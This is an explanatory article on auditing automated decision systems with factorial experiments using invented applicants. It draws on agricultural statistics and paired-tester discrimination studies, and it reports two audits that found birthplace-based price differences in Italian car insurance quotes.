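# Factorial experiments for auditing automated decision systems

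## Testing a decision system by experiment

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes in facts about a person and returns a decision or a number, such as a loan approval or an insurance premium. The law often bars the use of some of those facts, such as gender and ethnic origin. Compliance is hard to check because the firm that runs the program usually treats its workings as a trade secret. An auditor can still test the program by submitting applications from invented applicants and comparing the results. A factorial experiment is a systematic way of choosing which applicants to invent. Its statistical methods come from English farm trials of the 1920s and 1930s, and the practice of using invented applicants comes from tests of racial discrimination in jobs and housing.

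### Invented applicants and past records

An outside auditor has black-box access, which Cen and Alur define in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* as the ability to choose inputs x₁, …, x_N for an algorithm f and observe only the outputs f(x₁), …, f(x_N). The firm does not have to disclose its code, and the auditor can reuse the same queries after the firm replaces the algorithm. However, the auditor cannot determine from queries alone what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

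Cen and Alur also hold that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, whereas a hiring manager who knows about an audit can act differently during it. The guarantee holds only if the system handles the auditor's queries as it handles everyone else's. A website may not do this if it receives several hundred requests from one address in an afternoon.

Auditors invent applicants because a lender's records of real ones can show a gap between men and women even when the lender ignores gender. Suppose a lender charges 6% interest to anyone with a permanent job and 8% to anyone with a temporary one, and that half of the women who apply have temporary jobs but only a tenth of the men. The average woman then pays 7.0% and the average man 6.2%, a gap of 0.8 percentage points that comes entirely from the difference in jobs.

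Here an analyst could fix the problem by comparing only people with the same kind of job. Real lenders look at many more facts, some of which the analyst never sees. Economists have long used regression to adjust for the differences they can see, with mixed success. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, report that critics of this work object mainly to the choice of variables and the form of the model. The paper cites one researcher who got conflicting results on wage discrimination against black women in the United States, depending on whether she used household or census data.

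An auditor can invent two applicants whose applications agree in every field except gender. If the system returns 7% for one and 9% for the other, hidden differences between the applicants cannot explain the gap, because neither is a real person. Random noise or a change in the program between the two queries could explain it, but the auditor can measure the noise and guard against the change. This is why the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* credits such experiments with revealing a treatment effect, whereas records yield only a correlation.

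The causal claim covers only how the entry in the gender field affects this program's output for applicants like these. Finding out how much more women actually pay as a group still requires the files.

### Four loan applicants

A *factor* is a feature that the auditor varies, and its *levels* are the values the auditor gives it. A *profile* is one combination of levels, submitted as an invented applicant or customer. A *full factorial design* contains every combination of the chosen levels, so three factors with two, three and four levels need 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 profiles. *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) similarly defined a factorial experiment on agricultural plots as one that included all combinations of several sets of treatments.

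The smallest useful case has two factors with two levels each. Take an invented lender that quotes an annual interest rate. The auditor varies gender and type of job, and holds the age, income, loan amount and everything else on the form fixed. Gender is a *protected feature*, meaning one whose use in the decision the law bans or restricts. Type of job is a *context factor*, the name for any factor in the design that is not protected. The four quotes are:

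| | Permanent job | Temporary job |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Woman | 6.0% | 9.0% |

The two profiles in each column form a *protected pair*, which means they differ in only one protected feature. Switching from man to woman adds nothing in the first column and 2 points in the second. The *main effect* of gender is the average of those two changes, 1 point. Switching from a permanent to a temporary job adds 1 point for the man and 3 for the woman, so the main effect of job type is 2 points.

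The lender charges women more only if their job is temporary, a pattern that neither average shows. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, measured it as half the difference between the two effects, here (2 − 0)/2 = 1 point. Halving the difference gives the interaction the same precision as the main effects. It also lets the auditor recover the gender effect for each type of job by subtracting the interaction from the average gender effect or adding it. The gender effect is 1 − 1 = 0 for permanent jobs and 1 + 1 = 2 for temporary ones.

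An auditor who changes one factor at a time, as most people would by instinct, can miss discrimination. The lender asks a man with a permanent job for 6.0%. A woman with a permanent job also gets 6.0%, so gender seems not to matter. A man with a temporary job gets 7.0%, so a temporary job seems to add 1 point. These results suggest that a woman with a temporary job should pay 7.0%, but the lender asks her for 9.0%. The auditor misses this because the lender discriminates only against women with temporary jobs, and the auditor never sent that profile.

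An auditor who started instead from the woman with the temporary job would have found a gender effect of 2 points, but would have had no reason to suspect that it disappears for permanent jobs. Neither auditor could tell from the three answers whether the gender effect depends on the type of job.

The full design also makes better use of each query, because all four quotes enter both the gender comparison and the job comparison. If answers are noisy, an auditor who changed one factor at a time would need six queries, two for each of three profiles, to estimate both effects as precisely, and would still learn nothing about the interaction.

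Yates gave the example of a real trial on peas. Six plots received neither nitrogen nor potash and yielded 317.3 pounds in total. Six plots with nitrogen yielded 365.1, six with potash 307.5, and six with both 327.1. So nitrogen added 47.8 pounds on ground without potash and only 19.6 on ground with it. Yates remarked that someone who had tested nitrogen only on ground already treated with potash would have judged the response "quite trivial", and would have been badly wrong. The interaction in this trial was not statistically significant, and Yates recommended the average response of 33.7 pounds as the best estimate. The trial therefore shows how such a mistake could happen, but it doesn't prove that nitrogen and potash interact.

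Agricultural statisticians also developed three techniques that auditors can use to schedule queries. These matter because of noise and *drift*, a change in the system's answers unrelated to the profile.

- A *block* is a set of queries sent close together that share every context factor and differ only in protected features. In the loan example, the man and the woman with permanent jobs form one block, and the two with temporary jobs form another.
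- *Randomisation* means that the auditor leaves the order of the queries to chance. If the lender raises its rates at noon, the rise then has no systematic tendency to fall on women, or on temporary workers.
- *Replication* means sending the same profile more than once. Two identical queries form a *control pair*, and any difference between their answers can only be noise or drift.

### Fairness through unawareness

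The rule that the invented lender breaks has a name, *fairness through unawareness*. Write s for the protected feature, x for everything else on the form, and f(s, x) for the output. The system satisfies the rule if

f(s, x) = f(s′, x) for all s, s′ and x.

In words, changing only the protected feature never changes the output. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives this definition for a feature with two values. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) instead calls an algorithm fair so long as its decision process does not explicitly use protected attributes. A program that never receives s satisfies the equation automatically, but a program that receives s also satisfies it if the value of s never affects the output. The difference matters to an outsider because anyone who can submit a form can test the equation, while only someone with the code can check whether the program uses s.

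In the loan example, the equation holds for permanent jobs, where both quotes are 6.0%, but fails for temporary jobs, where the quotes are 7.0% and 9.0%. One failure refutes the rule if the difference is too large to be noise. Matching quotes are much weaker evidence that the rule holds, because it covers every possible value of x and the auditor has tried only two.

A main effect of zero does not prove unawareness. Suppose the lender charged women 1 point less than men for permanent jobs and 1 point more for temporary jobs. The differences would cancel, giving a main effect of zero for gender, yet the lender would be breaking the rule in every pair. A factorial test of unawareness therefore has to examine interactions as well as main effects.

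The rule is also weaker than most people's idea of fairness. The lender with the 0.8-point gap passes it because he ignored gender and charged by type of job. Type of job is a proxy in that case, a permitted fact that carries information about a forbidden one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), which gives location as its example of a proxy, judges unawareness generally insufficient for this reason. *Protecting the Protected Group* argues that blindness can also hurt the people it should help. If the same fact marks a good borrower in one group and a bad one in another, a lender who cannot see the group cannot tell the two apart and may find lending too risky.

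Still, the law often demands something close to unawareness. Insurers in the European Union have had to set premiums without regard to gender since December 2012. Most audit experiments also test for unawareness, according to *Testing discrimination in practice*, which calls it "blindness". Researchers have used invented drivers to test Italian car insurers for it, first in 2020, in a study that *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) catalogues, and again in *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025).

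### Farm trials and paired applicants

Factorial experiments in agriculture began at Rothamsted, a research station in England. A barley trial laid out there in 1852 had mineral fertilisers in strips along the field and nitrogen fertilisers in strips across it, so that every combination occurred somewhere. Yates admired the design but distrusted the layout because differences in soil could be mistaken for effects of the fertiliser. Each of the four plots treated with rape cake did better than any of the four without nitrogen, but the rape cake plots all lay in one strip, and better soil there could have produced the same result.

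The statistician Ronald Fisher, who joined Rothamsted in 1919, dealt with both matters in *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926). He argued for assigning treatments to plots at random and for varying several factors in one large trial. He thought it "wholly mistaken" to investigate only one question at a time, as was then the accepted practice. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, notes that Fisher could not then have pointed to a single successful experiment based on these principles. By 1935 many national agricultural research organisations were using them.

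In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Fisher also explained why pairs work, using Charles Darwin's experiment on maize. Darwin had grown the plants in pairs, one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised, with both members of a pair in the same pot. Fisher concluded that conditions need to be uniform only "between the objects whose response is to be contrasted", so different pairs can be in different pots without any loss of precision. An auditor should therefore send the two halves of a protected pair close together in time, but one pair may describe a student and the next a pensioner.

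Audits of this kind also have roots in activism. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that was not yet illegal (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*). In Britain in the 1960s, researchers sent matched actors of different ethnic origin to ask about the same jobs and homes. In the largest early study, in 1977, about 300 white and 300 black testers, in matched pairs, made 3,264 paired visits to estate and rental agents in 40 American metropolitan areas. Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* that simpler measures, such as house prices and neighbourhood segregation, were inadequate because they reflect the effects of discrimination, while the study aimed to measure unequal access itself.

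Sales agents favoured the white tester on whether homes were available in 39% of visits and the black tester in 24%. Wienk and colleagues used the 15-point difference as their measure of discrimination; for rentals, the difference was 27 points. Subtracting is sensible because an agent may tell two testers different things for reasons unrelated to race, and such differences should favour each tester about equally often.

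Human testers are hard to match because no two people are alike. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman called matching the "Achilles heel" of the method, and others suspected that minority testers might, perhaps unknowingly, act in ways that made them more likely to find discrimination. Written applications avoid most of these problems. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke introduced them in Britain in 1969, and Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan later used them in an American study, in which résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more replies than otherwise identical résumés with black-sounding names. Even in written applications, a name may suggest social class as well as race.

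An employer who received two identical applications by letter would have become suspicious, so researchers wrote two versions and swapped them between the groups to cancel any effect of style, as Riach and Rich describe. With an online quote form that has a box for gender, researchers need neither a second version nor a name that suggests gender, so the two profiles can differ by a single character.

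## Two audits of Italian car insurance quotes

Italian car insurance websites ask every customer for their gender and place of birth before showing a price. The law bars insurers from using gender to set the price, and the regulator has asked them not to use place of birth. In July 2020, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues collected quotes for invented drivers to check whether insurers comply (*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, 2021). *Testing software for non-discrimination* describes a larger audit that Marco Rondina and colleagues ran in January 2024. Three researchers worked on both audits, so the second is not a fully independent check of the first.

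### The limits on gender and birthplace

Every car on Italian roads must have liability insurance. Under a 2004 EU directive, insurers may not use gender to set different premiums for individuals, and the European Court of Justice confirmed this in 2011. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still allow indirect effects. For example, an insurer may charge more for a large engine even if more men than women drive such cars. Insurers may also still collect gender, for instance to monitor their mix of customers, so a quote form may legally ask for it. Because the law forbids only the direct use of gender, Fabris and colleagues tested for fairness through unawareness rather than for equal average prices.

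The limits on birthplace are weaker, and they arose from complaints. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, Udo Enwereuzor, an Italian-Nigerian policy adviser at the non-profit COSPE, phoned an insurer twice in 2002, gave a different nationality each time and got two different prices. COSPE also ran a more careful test. Its staff requested quotes using the real details of two Italian women aged 26 and 27. Where an insurer asked about nationality, birthplace or tax code, they sent further requests changing only those details.

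In 2010 a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued his insurer over a 30% surcharge for his citizenship. The insurance regulator, IVASS, found that a quarter of the companies in its sample took nationality into account. Zurich defended the practice to the immigration lawyers' association ASGI by saying that citizenship was a statistically proven predictor of risk, according to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, an Italian anti-racism website. Another company said it used birthplace as a stand-in for the country where a driver had learned to drive. Neither defence persuaded Italy's anti-discrimination office, UNAR, which in 2012 recommended equal premiums for Italians and foreigners, all else being equal. That year the European Commission told ASGI that charging by citizenship was contrary to EU law, because citizenship has no effect on the ability to drive. Two of the insurers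 in the lawsuit then promised to stop using citizenship, and the case ended.

An insurer that stops using citizenship to set prices can still charge by birthplace. In a letter of November 2014, which Cronache di ordinario razzismo's *Ivass stop tariffe rc auto discriminatorie* quotes, IVASS wrote that some insurers were adding a surcharge for people born in certain countries, a practice it considered highly discriminatory. It invited all insurers to make sure that their quotes took no account of the customer's country of birth. The letter is guidance, not a binding rule. It also refers to countries, so it is less clear that it covers an insurer who charges someone born in Naples more than someone born in Milan. Article 16 of the more recent EU Directive 2021/2118, as *Testing software for non-discrimination* summarises it, rules out surcharges based on nationality. This leaves a gap for surcharges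 based on birthplace, since a person born in Ghana may well be an Italian national.

### Seven factors and 2,160 drivers

Fabris and colleagues collected their quotes from a comparison website, where a driver fills in one form and receives offers from several insurers. Such sites accounted for 48% of Italian motor premiums in 2017, and the insurance groups on the site they used covered over 60% of the market. They chose factors that they expected to affect the price strongly, but used only levels that an ordinary driver might have. For example, they left out luxury cars, although these would probably have produced the highest quotes.

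| Factor | Levels | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | woman, man | the two options on the form |
| Birthplace | Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana, Laos | the largest cities of the north, centre and south; one EU country and two distant countries |
| Age | 18, 25, 32 | premiums vary most among young drivers |
| City of residence | Milan, Rome, Naples | of the ten largest cities, Milan has the lowest average premium and Naples the highest |
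| Car | 2020 Fiat Panda, 1.2-litre petrol; 2008 Fiat Bravo, 2.0-litre diesel | the best and worst for price among best-selling cars |
| Distance per year | 10,000 km, 30,000 km | more driving means more chances of an accident |
| Claims class | 0, 4, 9, 14, 18, none | the full range from best to worst |

The claims class is the Italian *bonus-malus* score, which runs from 1 for the best record to 18 for the worst. It falls by one after each year without an at-fault accident and rises by two after a year with one. The website separates drivers who have just reached class 1 from those who have been in it for a year or more, and the researchers called the second group class 0. New drivers start in class 14 unless they take over the class of a relative in the same household. A driver with no record should therefore get the same price as one in class 14.

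The three foreign birthplaces represent groups of very different sizes. Italy had more than 1.1 million Romanian citizens, 49,543 Ghanaians and 69 Laotians. An insurer can hardly have enough Laos-born customers to estimate how often they crash, so a surcharge for them probably reflects judgement rather than claims data.

The drivers aged 18, 25 and 32 had held a licence for 0, 7 and 14 years, so the effect of age in this audit includes the effect of experience. The researchers held fixed the features that did not depend on a factor: each driver was single, childless and employed, was the only driver of the car, and used it for both work and leisure.

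The full factorial design has 2 × 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 2,592 profiles. Italian law does not let 18-year-olds drive a car as powerful as the Bravo, so the researchers had to drop the profiles that combined the two. A third of the profiles have an 18-year-old driver and half of those have the Bravo, so this removed a sixth of the design, or 432 profiles. In the remaining 2,160, age and car are no longer fully balanced.

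They divided these into 180 blocks of 12. Within each block, they held the five context factors fixed and ran all 12 combinations of gender and birthplace, usually in one browser session. They randomized the order within and between blocks to guard against drift. To check for effects of session length and of A/B testing, in which a site shows visitors different versions to compare them, they planned to repeat each block's first query at the end of the block, which would have given 180 control pairs. Because of a design flaw, they ran these control queries only for the last 71 blocks, so the audit has no direct measure of noise for the first 109.

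Collecting the quotes took 17 days, at fewer than 200 queries a day to avoid disrupting the site. Each query returned 5 to 12 quotes, and the 2,160 profiles yielded 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

### How the auditors compared prices

Because a page can list a dozen quotes, Fabris and colleagues reduced each page to a single price in two ways so that they could compare pages. They used the cheapest quote, which is what matters to a driver who only wants to save money, and the average of the five cheapest, for a driver who shops around. They then subtracted one price from the other in each protected pair. This gave 1,080 differences for gender and 360 for each comparison of another birthplace with Milan.

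They described each set of differences with four measures.

- *Ties* are the share of pairs whose prices lie within €5 of each other. If insurers ignore the feature, ties should be about as common as in control pairs.
- The *median* is the middle difference when all of them stand in order. It shows whether one group usually pays more.
- The *5th and 95th percentiles* mark off the extremes. One pair in twenty has a difference below the first, and one in twenty has a difference above the second.
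- The *sign test* asks whether the differences lean one way more often than chance would allow. It ignores their size and counts only how many are positive and how many negative.

If neither group tended to pay more, each non-zero difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For example, if nine out of ten differences were positive, the p-value would be 2 × (10 + 1)/1,024, or about 0.02. A small p-value is evidence against unawareness, but a large one isn't evidence for it, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

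### Birthplace and gender

Age, city of residence, car and claims class had the largest average effects on price. Birthplace had a smaller average effect than any of these, and the average effect of gender was negligible. Distance driven mattered surprisingly little. Fabris and colleagues attributed this to the distance being self-reported and hard for insurers to check.

The paired differences are more informative. In the table, a positive figure means the driver named first paid more. The last row gives the control pairs.

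| Pair | Ties, cheapest quote | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Ties, five cheapest | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome – Milan | 23% | €10 | −€238 to €207 | 5% | €7 | −€202 to €240 |
| Naples – Milan | 27% | €27 | −€60 to €274 | 6% | €53 | −€50 to €331 |
| Romania – Milan | 37% | €17 | −€81 to €253 | 9% | €39 | −€86 to €225 |
| Ghana – Milan | 30% | €57 | −€90 to €553 | 5% | €84 | −€48 to €521 |
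| Laos – Milan | 30% | €56 | −€46 to €312 | 6% | €78 | −€60 to €437 |
| Woman – man | 78% | €0 | −€48 to €127 | 39% | €0 | −€173 to €187 |
| Identical queries | 93% | €0 | −€33 to €0 | 89% | €0 | −€6 to €11 |

Drivers born in Milan usually got lower quotes than drivers born elsewhere, and the sign test rejects chance for all five birthplaces compared with Milan. The p-values, some of them below 10⁻⁵⁰, are too small to take literally because the pairs are not all independent. Each block supplies two pairs for every birthplace comparison, one of women and one of men, and an insurer that ignores gender gives the same result for both. But even the weakest result, p = 0.0003 for Rome on the five cheapest quotes, would rise only to about 0.01 if half of the pairs were copies.

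Men and women were often quoted different prices, but the differences went both ways and roughly balanced. On the average of the five cheapest quotes, 61% of the gender pairs (roughly 660 of 1,080) differed by more than €5, compared with only 11% of the identical queries. The woman was quoted at least €187 more in one pair in twenty, and the man at least €173 more in another one in twenty. Because the differences roughly balance, the median for gender is zero on both measures, and the sign test shows no significant lean (p = 0.05 for the cheapest quote and 0.21 for the five cheapest). An auditor who looked only at the median and the sign test might conclude that insurers ignore gender.

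Gender pairs tie much less often on the average of the five cheapest quotes than on the cheapest quote alone, because a single insurer that uses gender can change the average. The control pairs had the same opportunity to differ on that average, and 89% of them still tied. The percentiles in the last row are rough because, with only 71 control pairs, they depend on the three or four most extreme pairs at each end. The shares of ties are more reliable, and the gap between 39% and 89% is far too wide for the small control group to explain.

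Four of the nine companies did not appear to use gender or birthplace. Fabris and colleagues concluded that the comparison site was probably not causing the differences by itself, since it would then have affected every company's quotes. They also concluded that an insurer can do business in this market without using either feature.

### Missing quotes

Besides prices, this audit looked at whether each insurer appeared on the page at all. Only one company quoted for all 2,160 profiles. In 2014, IVASS had tried seven driver profiles on six comparison sites and found that riskier drivers got fewer quotes. Some of the sites attributed the missing quotes to timeouts, where an insurer's computer answered too late, but IVASS could not tell from seven profiles whether they were right.

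The larger design makes timeouts a poor explanation for most of the missing quotes, because slow responses would not depend on the driver's profile in this way. One company never quoted for 18-year-olds and always quoted for everyone else. Another never quoted for drivers in class 18, the worst, but quoted for 1,787 of the other 1,800 profiles. A third always appeared for residents of Milan and Rome, but only 26% of the time for residents of Naples. A fourth, which appeared on only 4% of the pages, seemed to target Italian-born drivers of the small car with no claims history. If so, birthplace decided whether a driver got an offer from that company at all.

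On average, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds saw 9.8. Noise was much smaller. The number of quotes differed in 17% of the control pairs, always by one. The gaps also cost money, because in 26% of the pairs that differed only in age (18 or 32), the company with the cheapest quote for the older driver was missing from the younger driver's page.

They may be unlawful too. Italian law requires insurers to offer liability cover to every driver, whatever the risk. Since 2017 it has also required intermediaries to tell customers about the premiums of all the companies they have agreements with.

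Missing quotes also explain many of the largest gender differences. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of gender pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most. In 84% of these, the company that was cheapest for the man did not appear on the woman's page. An auditor who recorded only prices would wrongly conclude that these companies had quoted the women higher prices. Some of the missing quotes may well be accidents, such as occasional timeouts. But cheapest quotes differed by more than €5 in 22% of the gender pairs and only 7% of the control pairs, so accidents are unlikely to explain all of them.

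### A check on one insurer's own site

The comparison site might still have altered the prices it passed on. To check, the researchers repeated part of the design on one company's own website in the second half of December 2020, for a single product. They used only 32-year-olds in classes 0 and 4, because the company always quoted for them on the comparison site and they are more typical of Italian customers. This gave 2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 profiles in 24 blocks, each with a control query.

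The later round showed the same pattern. Drivers born in Naples were quoted a median of €144 more than drivers born in Milan, compared with €143 on the comparison site five months earlier. The median surcharge for drivers born in Ghana and Laos was €213, compared with €243 before. The median gender difference was again zero, with ties in 80% of the gender pairs and 96% of the control pairs. Because the two rounds took place months apart, they can't show exactly what the comparison site adds to a price, but they make it very unlikely that the site caused the birthplace gap.

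The audit's most striking figure also came from this company's own site. In one pair in twenty, the driver born in Ghana or Laos was quoted at least €1,116 more than the driver born in Milan. That figure covers one product from one company, so it is not evidence of a typical surcharge. All the summary figures for Ghana and Laos on that site are identical, although Italy has about 700 times as many Ghanaians as Laotians. The most likely reason is that the company puts both countries in one category, perhaps with many others.

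The company's form asked for the year of arrival in Italy, and the researchers entered 2004, two years before the driver got a licence. The old defence that birthplace is a proxy for the country where somebody learned to drive therefore does not work here.

### The 2024 audit

Rondina and colleagues returned to a comparison site in the second half of January 2024. They kept the seven original factors and added three: marital status (married, single or widowed), education (a master's degree or no qualification) and profession (employed or looking for work). Adding these to the old design would have multiplied it by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, giving 25,920 profiles. The site was also blocking automatic queries, even though the researchers sent them from changing internet addresses, and they had to collect some quotes by hand. So they dropped some of the old levels:

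- Rome as a place of residence, though they kept it as a birthplace.
- Age 18, because drivers of that age may use only low-powered cars. This also removed the inadmissible combinations.
- Romania, because it belongs to the EU.
- Class 14, because its results in 2020 had fallen between those of classes 9 and 18. The level for drivers with no record went too.

They also replaced Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, the countries with the largest African and Asian communities in Italy. The new design included all 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 7,680 profiles. The team collected about 700 quotes a day for two weeks, again using random order within and between blocks and control pairs.

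Foreign-born drivers still paid more. On the average of the five cheapest quotes, the median surcharge over a driver born in Milan was €252 for Morocco and €128 for China. The means were higher, at €371 and €200, because some surcharges were very large: one Moroccan-born driver in twenty paid at least €1,187 more. No pair of drivers born in Morocco and Milan tied, whereas 98% of the control pairs did. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives €200 for Morocco, which is the table's figure for China.)

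The two audits share only three comparisons between protected levels. The table shows them for the five cheapest quotes, with the control pairs below.

| Pair | Ties, 2020 | Ties, 2024 | Median, 2020 | Median, 2024 | 5th to 95th percentile, 2020 | 5th to 95th percentile, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome – Milan | 5% | 71% | €7 | €2 | −€202 to €240 | €0 to €9 |
| Naples – Milan | 6% | 4% | €53 | €113 | −€50 to €331 | −€199 to €382 |
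| Woman – man | 39% | 78% | €0 | €0 | −€173 to €187 | −€61 to €128 |
| Identical queries | 89% | 98% | €0 | €0 | −€6 to €11 | €0 to €0 |

The penalty for being born in Naples persisted, while the gap between Rome and Milan shrank almost to nothing and gender mattered in fewer pairs. But the audits differ too much to conclude that the treatment of people born in Naples got twice as bad. The 2020 figures include 18-year-olds and residents of Rome, and every driver was single and employed. The 2024 figures include widowed and unemployed drivers, and the quotes came from six companies instead of nine. Any of these changes could shift a median. The results for foreign birthplaces are even harder to compare, because the audits had none in common.

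In 2024, the median gender difference on the five cheapest quotes is zero, yet the sign test is significant (p < 0.05). Both can be true because the usual sign test drops pairs with no difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, 600 have identical prices, the woman pays more in 230 and the man pays more in 170. The median difference is zero, but a split at least as uneven as 230 to 170 would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. With 3,840 pairs, the 2024 audit could detect a slight gender difference that the 2020 audit, with 1,080, might have missed. Any such difference was tiny on average. Women paid a mean of €4 more, which is less than the €10 mean difference between identical queries.

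The new factors also affected prices. Drivers with no qualification paid a median of €99 and a mean of €236 more than those with a master's degree. Widowed drivers paid a median of €35 more than married ones, and jobseekers €22 more than employees. The two drivers in each pair gave the insurer the same age, so the age on the form can't explain these differences. This counts against Rondina and colleagues' suggestion that the features may serve as proxies for age. The effect of education nearly disappeared for drivers who took the cheapest offer, with a median difference of zero and ties in 77% of the pairs.

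City of residence had the largest effect of any feature in the paired analysis. Living in Naples instead of Milan added a median of €278 and a mean of €657. Insurers may take residence into account, and they had always charged more in Naples. The design also includes people born in Naples who live in Milan, so the effect of birthplace can be separated from that of residence.

The findings on missing quotes held only in part. Two of the six companies made at least one offer to every driver, and another still quoted less often for Naples than for Milan. But one company quoted almost only for drivers in class 18, the worst, and another quoted for about three-quarters of the profiles with the old diesel and none with the small new car. Some insurers evidently seek out risky drivers, perhaps because they can charge them more. The audit included no 18-year-olds, so it could not test the strongest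 pattern of 2020, the absence of quotes for drivers of that age.

The published paper on the second audit reports only that one company made fewer offers to drivers born in Morocco. The summary of *Auditing online software for bias*, a master's thesis by Regragui (2024), who co-wrote the paper, makes the broader claim that foreign-born drivers received fewer quotes.

### Replies from insurers and the state

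Neither paper names the insurers. After the first audit, a reporter for AlgorithmWatch created their own profiles and found that prices from Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te seemed to vary with birthplace. Quixa was one of the two insurers that had promised in 2012 to stop using citizenship. Neither Quixa nor Con.Te replied to the reporter.

Genertel denied using place of birth and objected to the method. Its spokesperson said that a made-up customer does not appear in the databases, and that this can change the price. The reporter pointed out that IVASS uses invented profiles too. The Padua researchers answered that, by Genertel's logic, any real driver missing from the database would get an invalid quote. A simpler reply is that both drivers in a protected pair are missing from the database, so their absence alone should affect both prices equally. For the objection to hold, the company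 would have to treat missing people differently according to where they were born.

Mps defended the practice by saying that drivers registered outside their place of birth, such as a Neapolitan in Rome, drive less and on quieter roads, and so have fewer accidents. In factorial terms, this is an interaction between birthplace and city of residence. A Neapolitan would pay less than a Milanese in Milan but more in Naples. Such a rule might help explain why the 2020 differences between Rome and Milan were large in both directions but had a median of only €7. This is a guess, because the published tables do not separate the birthplace differences by city. Even if Mps is right about the accidents, a price that depends on birthplace violates unawareness.

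Lawsuits have changed how individual insurers set prices. Linear stopped using nationality-related pricing after a Bologna court issued a decree in 2018, in a case that Enwereuzor had brought with ASGI. Cronache di ordinario razzismo's *La discriminazione non è più assicurata* reports that Admiral agreed to stop charging by nationality in an out-of-court settlement with ASGI. These cases came from complaints by customers and campaigners, and no court or regulator appears to have acted on either audit by late 2026.

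Italian authorities have since turned to other problems in the market. In June 2026 the competition authority opened an inquiry with IVASS into car insurance. Radiocor's *Rc Auto* lists the inquiry's subjects as claims classes, the compensation procedure, tracking devices in cars, and whether complicated offers make comparison sites less useful, but not birthplace. The industry minister, Adolfo Urso, wants to end higher prices for southern drivers by tying premiums to data from tracking devices, according to QuiFinanza's *Basta sovrapprezzo RC auto al Sud* (2026). By November 2026 the lower house of parliament was discussing a reform to stop postcodes from affecting the price, according to QuiFinanza's *Riforma Rc auto, stop alla differenza Nord-Sud* (2026). If it passes, insurers may have more reason to consider drivers' birthplace, which is a rough guide to the postcode they could no longer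 use.

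## Building a full factorial design and estimating effects

To build a full factorial design, an auditor lists every combination of the chosen levels and then checks whether the system will accept that many queries. Often it won't, and the auditor has to cut levels, as Rondina and colleagues did in 2024. Estimating the effects is easier, because each one is calculated by adding up the same results with a different pattern of plus and minus signs.

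### From a form to a list of profiles

Suppose the invented lender of the loan example puts its form online and accepts 50 requests a day from one visitor. An auditor can turn the form into a design in five steps:

1. Choose the factors and their levels. Here they are gender (2 levels) and birthplace (4) as protected features, and type of job (2), age (3) and loan amount (3) as context factors.
2. Fix every other field. All the applicants have the same income, no children and no other debts.
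3. Form the *Cartesian product*, the set of all combinations that take one level from each factor. A short program can do this with one nested loop per factor.
4. Count the profiles: 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144. They make 18 blocks, one for each combination of context factors, with 8 profiles in each.
5. Set the cost against the limit. One control query per block brings the total to 162, which takes four days at 50 a day.

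Choosing the context factors takes the most judgement. A factor is worth including if the program might treat men and women differently at one level of that factor but not at another. A factor that only adds the same amount to everybody's price uses up queries without helping to find discrimination. Auditors rarely know in advance which factors interact with gender, so a sensible guess is to pick those that influence the price most, as Fabris and colleagues did.

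Testing each factor at only two levels keeps the design small but can miss a nonlinear effect. If a lender charges 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds the same and gives everyone in between a discount, an auditor who tests only those two ages will find no effect of age. Software testers handle long ranges by *equivalence partitioning*, which *Combinatorial testing* (2021) describes as dividing the range into classes and using one value to represent each. This works only if the classes match the ones the program uses. If the auditor puts ages 18 to 30 in one class and the lender changes its rates at 25, the result depends on which age the auditor picks.

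Holding a field constant limits the finding to profiles with that value. For example, an auditor who uses only childless applicants cannot detect a lender that penalises mothers. Some fields also have to change with a factor to keep the profile believable, as the licence date did with age in the 2020 insurance audit.

Each new factor multiplies the number of queries by its number of levels. Adding marital status with three levels to the loan design would increase the queries from 162 to 486 and the time needed from four days to ten. The table shows the growth at 200 queries a day, roughly the pace of the 2020 insurance audit.

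| Factors | Profiles with two levels each | Days | Profiles with three levels each | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 243 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 2,187 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 59,049 | 296 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 164 | 14,348,907 | 71,745 |

*Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter for engineers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises against full factorial designs with five or more factors. That makes sense in a factory, where each run uses up material and machine time. Queries take far fewer resources, and the insurance audits used seven and ten factors. An auditor who is over the limit should first drop whole levels or factors, which leaves a smaller full factorial design. Dropping individual profiles upsets the balance between the factors.

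### Effects as sums with plus and minus signs

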